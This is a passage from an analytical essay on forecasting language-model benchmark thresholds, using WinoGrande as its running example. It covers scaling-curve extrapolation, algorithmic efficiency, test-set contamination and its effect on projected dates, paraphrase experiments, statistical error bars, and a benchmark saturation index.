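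Finnveden replied that his data were too noisy to extrapolate from the last few points. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a power law to the remaining error of only those models that scored more than halfway from chance to the maximum. This would make sense if early progress on a benchmark is a poor guide to progress near the maximum, which he found plausible.

He had a point about the data. The formula with one bend has six constants, and there were only eight GPT-3 models from which to estimate them. A curve that flexible can match past scores closely and still give almost any forecast. The objection to the S-curve is also sound, since its symmetry is assumed only for convenience.

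Both WinoGrande scores in the example are past the halfway mark, so the compromise applies to them. With a ceiling of 99%, GPT-3 had 21.3 points left to gain and GPT-4 had 11.5. A power law through these gaps puts 90% about 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute beyond GPT-4, and 94% about 2.4. The S-curve gave 0.6 and 1.9, and a straight line through the raw scores gives 0.5 and 1.2. The three shapes nearly agree on 90%, but their estimates for 94% differ by a factor of about 17 in compute, which is still less than the difference made by moving the ceiling between 99% and 95%.

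### How large the errors are

Two points can't show how often such projections are wrong. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the method on 36 models from 11 families, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then calculated the compute an efficiently trained model would need to reach that loss. They fitted S-curves to the smaller models only and compared the extrapolations with the larger models' actual scores.

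Projections one order of magnitude ahead had an average error of six percentage points for combined scores on two large collections of tests, MMLU and BIG-Bench, and the errors grew with distance. When all the available models scored near chance, the fitted curve contained almost no information about when scores would rise sharply.

Individual tasks were harder to predict than the combined scores. Epoch AI could predict over half of them to within 10%, which was clearly better than guessing each task's average, but its predictions for a minority were off by much more. Multiple-choice tasks were particularly hard to predict. If WinoGrande were still in the steep part of its curve, the errors in predicting it would probably be on the larger side of what the study found, because it is a single multiple-choice benchmark.

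An error of six points would cover almost the whole distance from GPT-4's score to the human baseline. Errors near a ceiling will normally be smaller than that, because there is less room for them, but each point takes more compute to gain. Around the 94% mark on the 99% curve, another order of magnitude of compute adds 2.3 points, so an error of one point in the projected score shifts the compute needed to reach the threshold by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. On the 95% curve, another order of magnitude adds only 0.6 points, and the same error shifts the compute needed by about 1.6 orders of magnitude. A projection can therefore be close to the actual score and still be years off on the date.

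Epoch AI put the human level on BIG-Bench at 80% and expected scores to pass it at around 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with about a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The second figure is about eight times the first, even for a combined score and a threshold well short of 100%.

Another difficulty with fitting a curve to many developers' models is that the curve follows their average score, while a threshold is reached when the best model crosses it. Work from 2026 on "prescriptive scaling" addresses this by estimating the score attainable with a given amount of compute. That estimate is more relevant to a forecasting question, and it will usually imply an earlier crossing than the average does. It doesn't predict which training methods developers will have by the time they use the compute, and those methods have changed a lot.

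### From compute to a calendar date

Suppose that a score is d orders of magnitude of compute away. If developers add g orders of magnitude of compute a year, and better methods reduce the compute needed for any given score by h orders a year, then

years until the score = d / (g + h)

Almost three years passed between the GPT-3 and GPT-4 papers, and compute grew by 1.8 orders of magnitude in that time, or about 0.64 orders of magnitude a year. If compute keeps growing at that pace and the ceiling on WinoGrande scores is 99%, a model would reach 94% in early 2026, three years after GPT-4. A ceiling of 97% moves the date to late 2026, and a ceiling of 95% moves it to the middle of 2028. The forecast date for 90% is in the first half of 2024 under all three ceilings.

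This calculation leaves out h because including it would count better methods twice. GPT-4 benefited from three years of better methods as well as from more compute, so the slope between the two models already includes both. For Finnveden's original curves, the gains from better methods do have to be added separately, because his eight models all came from the same developer using the same methods.

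In the two-point version, the compute figures cancel out. The log odds rose by 0.92 in 2.8 years, or 0.33 a year. At that rate, the remaining 0.99 takes three years, whether GPT-4 used 10²⁵ FLOP or 10²⁶. Knowing the compute helps only if a forecaster expects the growth rate of compute or efficiency to change.

Both do seem to have changed. In 2020 Finnveden wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if efficiency improved by one or two orders of magnitude over five years. A later estimate for 2012 to 2023 put the gain at about threefold a year, or 2.4 orders of magnitude over five years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated between 16-fold and 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, by drawing a line through the models that had reached each level of capability with the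 least compute so far.

The table shows how these rates would change the projected WinoGrande date, with a ceiling of 99%. In each projection, efficiency improves threefold a year up to GPT-4 and at the stated rate afterwards, while compute keeps growing as before.

| Yearly gain in efficiency after GPT-4 | Estimate from | Years from GPT-4 to 94% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | the 2012–2023 trend | 3.0 |
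| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues | 2.4 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.8 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 1.4 |

The rates in the last two rows are probably too fast for this purpose. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that the result comes mainly from including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute, so later models could match them with far less. The commenter expected the figure to fall back towards earlier estimates if those two models were excluded. MIRI's figure also concerns the resources needed to catch up with a level that some model has already reached, whereas a threshold forecast is about a level that no model has reached yet.

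Growth in compute has also become harder to rely on. Kaplan, whose scaling law Finnveden used in 2020, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026, he wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute.

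If compute had kept growing as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the largest models would have reached about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, at least 17 times what most of Anthropic's models used. The WinoGrande curve with a 99% ceiling predicts a score of about 90% for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, less than three points above GPT-4. A forecaster reading dates off that curve would conclude that the 2026 models still needed more than ten times as much compute to match the human baseline. The curve, which assumes the training methods of 2020 to 2023, is almost certainly wrong, because the 2026 models far outperform GPT-4 on much harder tests.

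Going back to loss as the measure doesn't fix the method, because developers now train models further after they have learned to predict text. This further training, reinforcement learning, rewards a model for solving problems and can raise its scores a great deal without lowering the loss measured at the earlier stage. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for several OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single scale estimated from many benchmarks.

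| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss but score 22 points apart, while GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss and comes third. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140. Finnveden's method depends on models with equal losses getting about equal scores, which is false for these models. It may still hold for models that haven't had the later training, and many academic groups run WinoGrande on such models.

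OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, defends loss as a long-run measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that lower loss makes entirely new abilities possible, and that reasoning techniques then draw them out. He concedes that loss misses the gains from reasoning, and that nobody knows how low it can go. He also writes that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and a threshold forecast needs that information.

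A forecast based on the published losses could get the timing badly wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), notes that they differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A forecaster watching only the losses would have seen almost no progress at OpenAI from 2023 to late 2025. Losses then fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. He thinks AI systems could produce many improvements in training methods in quick succession as early as 2027. If so, h would rise sharply soon after forecasters had settled on a value for it.

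Some forecasters now fit scores against date instead of compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) does this for four measures of capability. It fits several curves to each, including a straight line and one that keeps getting steeper, and compares how well they predict results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Fitting against date avoids having to guess how much compute secret training runs used, but a fit made before reasoning models arrived would have put later thresholds on those three measures too far in the future.

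## How contamination distorts scores and forecasts

The projections so far use reported scores without correcting for contamination, which is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall answers that it might not have been able to work out, so its score may overstate its ability. Even two extra points on a score can move a projected date by a year or more.

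### Degrees of contamination

How much a leak helps depends on what got into the training data.

- Items with their answers. The model can answer these from memory alone.
- Items without their answers. GPT-3's developers found that over 90% of the items in three reading tests shared text with its training data. In every overlap they inspected, the training data contained the passage but not the questions and answers. Similarly, a WinoGrande sentence with its blank still open gives nothing away, but one with the right name filled in gives away everything.
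- Reworded items. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call these semantic duplicates. They share a test item's logic but not its wording, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.
- Similar tasks. A developer can train a model on new items in the benchmark's style without using the test itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls this "benchmaxxing" and treats it as a separate problem from leaked items. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande's training items is an open version of the same thing.

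Shortcut learning differs from all of these because the writing habits that AfLite was meant to remove also help a model with items it has never seen. Keeping the answers private protects a test against contamination but not against shortcuts.

It can be hard to tell whether a model trained on contaminated data has learned a real skill or a shortcut. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3, a model whose training data is public, on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning test called MuSR. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both that half and the untouched half. It stayed flat on a related test, but this is weak evidence that the gain was specific to MuSR, because the model was close to guessing there. The model seems to have learned something that helps across MuSR but perhaps on little else, which is consistent with a shortcut.

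### Searching for copies

Developers usually check for contamination by looking for long runs of words that a test item shares with the training data. GPT-3's developers used runs of 8 to 13 words, depending on the length of a test's items, and ignored punctuation and capitals. They had intended to delete the overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining would have cost too much, so they compared the model's score on all items with its score on the items without overlap.

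They reported that this check flagged 45% of the 273 original Winograd sentences, but their detailed counts show 164 flagged, or 60%. They also reported that the score was 2.6% lower on the clean sentences. They confirmed by hand that 132 of the schemas were in the training data, though in a different format from the test. The same check flagged nothing in WinoGrande's validation set.

OpenAI used a simpler check for GPT-4. It stripped out spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character stretches from each item, and flagged the item if any of them appeared in the training data. This flagged about 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 WinoGrande items. The check can miss copies with slightly different wording, and it can raise false alarms because it mostly leaves out the answers.

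Other searches show a similar contrast between the two tests. The RedPajama and Pile figures come from Gevers and colleagues, who took the figures for the Winograd sentences from earlier work.

| Where researchers looked | Original Winograd sentences | WinoGrande validation set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training data | 45% | none |
| RedPajama, a public training corpus | 58.2% | 1.7% |
| The Pile, another public corpus | about 30% | none |
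| The web, up to 2023 | | 1.1% |

The last figure comes from *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), which also reports shares of 29.1% for MMLU and 45.8% for C-Eval, two benchmarks built from exam questions. WinoGrande's share grew by only 0.2 percentage points in three years. The workers wrote new items for WinoGrande, whereas the exam questions were already online.

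Sources disagree on whether WinoGrande is contaminated. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024), a collection of reports from researchers, lists it as contaminated for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B. But it cites Levesque's 2012 paper on the original Winograd schemas as the source of the dataset, so some of these entries may refer to the older test.

All of these searches can miss reworded items. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by meaning and found semantic duplicates of every item in MBPP, a test of short Python programs. GPT-3's method would have removed 0.10% of those duplicates, and 6.09% of the duplicates for a set of programming-contest problems. Spiesberger and colleagues did not search for duplicates of WinoGrande items, so the share of WinoGrande items with reworded copies in the training data could be well above 1%.

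Another approach is to check whether a model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved examples and a question, then let them keep writing after answering. It counted a leak only when a model produced another test item in full, with the correct answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a typo.

On WinoGrande, the four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of the items, far more than the 1% found by text searches. The paper doesn't count these matches as signs of leakage, because a model that has just read one sentence of a pair can produce the other by changing a word and switching the answer. The rates support that decision because they are nearly the same for all four models, whereas on OpenBookQA, a science test, ERNIE reproduced 85% of the items and the other three reproduced none.

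### What leaked items add to a score

If c is the share of items that leaked, then

observed score = (1 − c) × clean accuracy + c × accuracy on leaked items

GPT-3 scored 86.2% on the 40% of Winograd sentences that didn't overlap with its training data and 90.2% on the other 60%, for an overall score of 88.6%. With so few sentences, the four-point gap is about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

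Subtracting clean accuracy from both sides gives the inflation:

inflation = c × (accuracy on leaked items − clean accuracy)

A leak therefore matters only if it is large and the model would otherwise have got many of the leaked items wrong. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande, and OpenAI estimated that about 0.9% of the items had leaked. If GPT-4 answered every leaked item correctly, its accuracy on the clean items was (87.5 − 0.9)/0.991, or 87.4%, so contamination added about 0.1 points. If 45% had leaked, as for GPT-3 on the Winograd sentences, clean accuracy would have been (87.5 − 45)/0.55, or about 77%. Contamination would have added a full point only if about 7% of the items had leaked, which is eight times OpenAI's estimate.

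*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses a harsher correction, the "Anti-Hack" score, which marks every leaked item wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this cuts ERNIE's score from 91% to 17%. Most of that drop comes from the scoring rule. ERNIE reproduced 80.1% of the problems, so its remaining 17.2 points came from the other 19.9%, of which it got about 86% right. If those problems had not leaked and were no harder than the rest, leakage added about five points to the original score, rather than the 74 that the correction removes. But they may have leaked too, since a model that can reproduce four-fifths of a test was probably trained on the rest as well.

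### The WinoWhat experiments

Even if few exact copies are found, models could have learned WinoGrande from reworded copies or in later stages of training. Gevers and colleagues tested this by rewording the validation set and checking whether scores dropped. Their version, WinoWhat, moves the blank to the end of each sentence, so "The _ was closer" becomes "the closer choice was the _".

Five language models proposed rewordings, and the researchers chose the best one for each item and edited 433 of these by hand. After they rejected invalid items, 1,185 sentences remained. Three annotators checked a sample of 100, and all three accepted 85.

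| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 13B | 72% | 62% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 68% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
| OPT 1.3B | 60% | 53% |
| OPT 6.7B | 66% | 54% |
| OPT 13B | 65% | 56% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

Every model scored 6 to 12 points lower. The researchers also sorted the items by the kind of knowledge they required (physical, social, numerical, temporal or spatial), and scores fell in every category.

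The researchers found little evidence that memorisation explains the lower scores on reworded sentences. They tested two older model families with public training data. Pythia's data, The Pile, contained none of the validation items, yet the largest Pythia model still fell from 63% to 52%. The data for the first Llama models, RedPajama, contained 22 items, each appearing once and all in academic papers. The Llama models showed no statistically significant advantage on those 22. A test on so few items could easily have missed a real effect, but memorising all 22 would have raised the largest Llama model's score of 77% by only about 0.4 points, far less than the ten points it lost on the reworded sentences.

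They also reworded 100 items from WinoGrande's private test set and 100 of the old Winograd sentences. Averaged over the ten models in the table, scores fell by 9 points on the private items, the same as on the public validation set. If memorised answers had caused the fall, it should have been smaller on the private items. Scores fell by 24 points on the Winograd sentences, and memorisation may well explain part of that larger fall because many of those sentences are in training data.

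Gevers and colleagues changed the scoring method along with the wording, which may better explain the WinoGrande result. Partial scoring needs words after the blank, and the reworded sentences have none, so they compared the probabilities of the two options themselves. As with full scoring, a noun can then score higher simply because it is common. They consider their method a better measure of how well a model identifies what the blank refers to. But they concede that their results can't separate the effect of the new scoring from that of the rewording, and suggest another version of the test that leaves the blank in its original place.

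The change of scoring method probably accounts for much of the drop, because it would lower scores on both public and private items, and both fell. Clumsy sentences may also have contributed. One of the examples the researchers gave the language models reverses the answer. In the original, a woman with a new dress and an old hat thinks one of them will be less noticeable, but the reworded version asks which will be more noticeable. The researchers checked the results by hand, so it is unclear how many such errors remained.

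A steady score on reworded items does not prove that a model is uncontaminated. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) used programming tasks with four plausible answers and no clue to the right one. Singh trained two copies of each model, giving each copy the answers to a different half of the tasks. Knowing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded versions. A score can also fall on reworded items without any contamination, so paraphrase tests are weak evidence for or against contamination.

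### What models remember

Whether score inflation grows from one model to the next depends partly on how well larger models retain leaked items. For *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and planted items from seven benchmarks, including WinoGrande, in the training data. They then compared accuracy on the planted items with accuracy on similar held-out items.

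With training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, larger models gained more from contamination. Four copies of each item added 5 points for a model with 124 million parameters and 20 points for one with 1.6 billion. More training text reduced the gain. The Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Twelve copies added 18 points when the smallest model was trained on twice that amount, but there was no measurable gain at 15 times that amount.

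When model size and text increased together according to the rule, the gain from four copies rose from 6 points to 11 and then levelled off at about 16. These gains apply only to the leaked items, so if 1% of a benchmark leaked, a 16-point gain on those items would raise the whole score by 0.16 points.

Further training on new text reduces the effect of contamination because models forget earlier examples. Bordt and colleagues added four copies of WinoGrande and three other benchmarks partway through the training of OLMo-7B, and average accuracy on these benchmarks rose by 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, on ordinary text, the WinoGrande score no longer differed significantly from the clean model's. The effect of heavy repetition may last longer. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a significant effect from 144 copies even after long further training, whereas Bordt and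 colleagues saw the effect of that many copies disappear in their smallest model.

GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it should have retained leaked benchmark items unusually well. Many later models were trained on over 200 tokens per parameter. The score inflation from a single copy seen early in training has therefore probably shrunk since 2020, even though models have grown. But the number of copies online tends to increase as a benchmark ages, and a model has little time to forget items that appear near the end of training.

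### The effect on a projected date

A forecaster may want to know when a reported score will reach 94%, or when a model could score 94% on items it has never seen. Contamination makes the first date earlier, so it comes before the second.

If reported scores rise in a straight line by s points a year and contamination inflates them by a constant k points, clean accuracy reaches any threshold k/s years after the reported score does. If the inflation instead grows by r points a year, clean accuracy rises by only s − r points a year, so the delay is longer for higher thresholds.

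The S-curve through GPT-3's 77.7% and GPT-4's 87.5%, with a 99% ceiling, behaves in much the same way. The table shows the clean accuracy projected after subtracting various assumed amounts of inflation from those two scores.

| Supposed inflation | Clean scores | Years from GPT-4 to 90% | Years from GPT-4 to 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7%, 87.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 2 points in both | 75.7%, 85.5% | 1.7 | 3.9 |
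| 0 in GPT-3, 2 in GPT-4 | 77.7%, 85.5% | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 in GPT-3, 0 in GPT-4 | 75.7%, 87.5% | 0.8 | 2.6 |

If contamination inflates both scores by two points, a clean score would reach 94% about 11 months later than the reported scores suggest. If it inflates only the larger model's score, the delay is twice as long, because part of the apparent progress came from contamination. If the inflation instead faded with the larger model, progress was faster than it appeared and the date is earlier.

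The measured figures are much smaller than these. GPT-3's score shows no inflation and GPT-4's is inflated by a tenth of a point, which moves the date when clean accuracy crosses 94% by one month. The choice of ceiling moved the same date by more than two years, so it matters far more than contamination for these two models. Contamination could matter more for newer models. A model with a clean accuracy of 90% would score 94% if 40% of the items had leaked and it had memorized them all.

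Contamination can also push scores above the maximum that a forecaster has assumed. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that including a single copy of the test set of MATH, a set of competition problems, in the training data took models below the error that the scaling law for clean models treats as irreducible. These models had at most 344 million parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to large ones. Still, forecasters can't rely on a curve fitted to clean models to predict how high a contaminated model can score.

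### Whether contamination has bent the trends

Recent evidence on benchmarks in general is mixed. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for inflated scores on AIME 2025, a maths exam from February 2025. All the models they compared were released after MATH-500, an older maths test, but only some were released after AIME 2025 and could have trained on its questions. If leaked questions had raised AIME scores, these later models should have done better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. They did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant among the 90 models (p = 0.15).

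A test of this size could miss a modest effect, and the comparison can't detect contamination that raises both scores equally. Zhang and colleagues' "prescriptive scaling" curves, which estimate attainable scores from compute, worked well for later models on four of six benchmarks. On a set of hard maths problems, the attainable score kept rising, which could reflect better training, more exposure to similar problems, or both.

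Spiesberger and colleagues suspect that some of the progress on reasoning benchmarks comes from reworded test items. They estimated from Olmo 3's data that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. When they added reworded MuSR items at that rate, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher than clean versions trained without them, on items whose duplicates neither version had seen. For Olmo, part of that gap arose because the clean version got worse during training. The experiment shows that reworded items can raise scores by this much, but it does not measure how much they have raised the scores of the models forecasters rely on. Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as partly shallow, not illusory.

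The evidence against particular models is stronger. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tests whether two models from the Chinese company Moonshot would mention hidden grading rules that were not in their instructions. Kimi K3 did so on 1 of 63 computer tasks and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 9. If leaked rules also raised the newer model's score, the trend between the two models would overstate the real improvement, as in the table's third row.

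One contaminated model can be enough to distort a threshold forecast. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE ranked first of the four base models on reported scores, but last when its leaked items were given no credit. The first model to reach a threshold is more likely than most to have an inflated score. A forecaster who cares about the ability behind the score would do well to wait until a second developer's model has also reached the threshold before treating it as reached.

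## What saturation is and what it hides

Even a benchmark with no contamination stops being useful to a forecaster once the best models all score about the same on it. Researchers call this saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are both too close together to tell the models apart statistically and near the highest score the benchmark allows.

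### Human level, stalled trends and solved tasks

Models can pass human level on a benchmark without saturating it. On WinoGrande, where the human baseline is 94%, the fine-tuned system UNICORN scored 91.2% in 2021 and another, ST-MoE, scored 96.1% in 2022. The difference between their scores is nearly six times its standard error, so WinoGrande could still be used to distinguish between systems around human level.

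Scores can also stop rising well below the ceiling. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives three possible reasons for a record that has stopped rising: methods have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the test, or scores have reached its ceiling. Lost interest is the most likely reason WinoGrande's published few-shot record has stayed at 88.5% since March 2024.

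Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top models bunch together below the ceiling. A new method can end stagnation, and Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in slides on the study, give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles. Such jumps are common. Ott and colleagues sorted 1,079 curves of record scores on language and vision benchmarks by shape and found that 460 grew steadily, 378 rose early and then flattened, and 241 stayed nearly flat and then jumped. A forecaster who assumed that a flat curve would stay flat would therefore often have been wrong. Some of the flat stretches may be gaps in the data, since the study's database held only about a third of the record results in a sample that Ott and colleagues checked.

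A plateau can also depend on training compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP can score at most about 42% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. That is far below the benchmark's ceiling, and models trained with more compute score higher. The limit for a given amount of compute barely changed from one group of releases to the next.

A saturated benchmark also doesn't mean that models have solved the task behind it. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on WinoGrande, three other commonsense benchmarks and eight tasks that should need the same kind of knowledge, such as understanding an indirect request. It then tested whether the commonsense scores helped predict a model's results on those eight tasks, after accounting for its size and its scores on tests of grammar, maths and science. The commonsense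 scores helped most consistently on two tasks, one about people's false beliefs and one about whether a series of physical events is plausible, but helped little with sarcasm. The models also ranked differently on WinoWhat, the reworded WinoGrande, than on the original, whereas their order stayed mostly the same on reworked versions of the other three benchmarks.

The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters, and some of the eight tasks had fewer than 100 items, so the results may not carry over to the strongest models. According to Akhtar and colleagues, *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that scores depend much less on details of the test set-up once models have saturated a benchmark. None of the models that Gevers and colleagues tested on both WinoGrande and WinoWhat scored above 78% on WinoGrande, so their lower scores on the reworded sentences don't show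 whether a model that scored 96% would also do worse.

### How far apart two scores must be

Whether a benchmark can tell two models apart depends on how many items it has. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger set that the test's makers could have written. Another sample would have given a slightly different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

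SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. For a model that scores 90% on WinoGrande's 1,267 validation items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1267), or 0.84 percentage points. If two such models are measured independently, the standard error of the gap between them is √2 times as large, or 1.19 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which would happen about one time in 20 if the models were equally good. The two models' scores must therefore differ by about 2.3 points, or 30 items, for the gap to be significant.

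Comparing the models item by item reduces the gap needed, because models tend to find the same items hard. Miller gives the standard error in that case as

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across items. If r is 0.5, a gap of about 1.7 points is enough. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap is about the same as that of a single score. That is what r = 0.5 implies for two models with similar scores, so a forecaster who has only the published percentages can use 1.7 points as a rough guide.

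Small benchmarks are much less precise. On HumanEval, which has only 164 problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart reliably if they are measured independently, and by 8 if they are compared problem by problem. Also averaging many answers to each problem lowers this to between 2 and 4 points, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Averaging doesn't help on WinoGrande when testers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two options, since the model then gives the same answer every time.

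These formulas cover the choice of items and randomness in a model's answers, but not other variation, such as prompt wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If that applied to WinoGrande, two independently measured models would have to differ by 3.9 to 5.8 points to be told apart. *Signal and Noise* (2025), which used 30 benchmarks and 375 models, found that scaling laws predict scores more accurately on less noisy benchmarks.

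The standard error doesn't matter for some forecasts, such as when a model will score 90% on WinoGrande. A score of 90.1% counts, because the forecast is about those particular items. Wang compares this to a driving theory test with published questions, where a learner needs to know only those questions. The standard error does matter when a forecaster treats the score as a measure of a broader ability.

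As scores approach the ceiling, the gap needed to show that one model is better than another gets smaller, but the room for improvement shrinks faster. The table assumes independent measurements and a ceiling of 97% on WinoGrande's validation set.

| Best model's score | Gap needed to show that a later model is better | Room below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 3.2 points | 19 points |
| 90% | 2.3 points | 7 points |
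| 94% | 1.8 points | 3 points |
| 96% | 1.5 points | 1 point |

The two quantities are equal at a score of about 95.4%. Even a model at the ceiling would not have a significant lead over a model that scored above that. Comparing the models item by item raises the limit only to about 95.9%. ST-MoE's 96.1% is above both limits, so by 2022 WinoGrande could measure little further improvement in fine-tuned systems. The published few-shot record of 88.5% still leaves room for about four successive significant improvements.

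### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the same reasoning into an index that anyone can calculate from a public leaderboard.

1. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best score, s₅.
2. Estimate the standard error of the gap between them as √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n).
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get R.
4. The index is e^(−R²).

The index is close to 1 when the five scores are bunched together and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

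For MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, the top five scores range from 98.2% to 99.2%. The formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points, so R is 1.0/3.4, or about 0.30, and the index is 0.92.

Step 2 divides by √n, where ordinary statistics would divide by n. Benchmarks range from a few dozen items to hundreds of thousands, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want the largest ones to get a low index just because of their size. This choice makes the standard error much larger than the usual one. The last column of this table gives the gap in ordinary standard errors, calculated from the study's figures.

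| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth | Index | Gap in ordinary standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 1.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 2.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | 4.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | 8.7 |

LiveCodeBench, a programming test, falls in the "high" category even though its best and fifth-best models can probably be told apart. The order of the benchmarks is more trustworthy than the categories. When Akhtar and colleagues replaced √n with n, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but more than 80% of the benchmarks changed category.

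WinoGrande, one of the benchmarks in the study, shows how much this choice matters. Without fine-tuning, five models (Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4, PaLM, Gemma 2 27B and GPT-3.5) have reported scores between 81.6% and 88.5%. Those scores give an index of 0.51, which counts as moderate saturation. Using n instead of √n makes the index almost zero, and ignoring the number of items makes it 0.98.

The index also doesn't measure how close scores are to the benchmark's ceiling, because it uses the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, but the best models score only about 79% on it, and Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe this as stagnation.

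*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the index to compare types of task. On the maths benchmarks with high saturation, the best scores were nearly perfect. Most writing benchmarks also had high saturation, but their best scores were well below the maximum. The best scores on two question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC, were also well below the maximum. Majumdar suggests that these tasks have a lower ceiling because the right answer depends on information missing from the prompt, or on the reader's taste. That is plausible, and WinoGrande's ambiguous items are a small example. But a high index alone doesn't rule out a better method in future.

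### Which benchmarks last longer

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, taken mainly from the reports of major AI developers. They also recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, including its age, its size, who wrote the items and whether the answers were public. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and very high for 14. The share with high or very high saturation was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant.

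Keeping the test data private made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers learn what kind of items a test contains and improve their models on similar ones, even if no test items leak. This is consistent with the results on WinoGrande, where fine-tuned systems scored above 90% on test items whose answers were private. But only four of the 60 benchmarks had private test data, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

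Asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice didn't reduce saturation either. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which seems to account for most of the difference.

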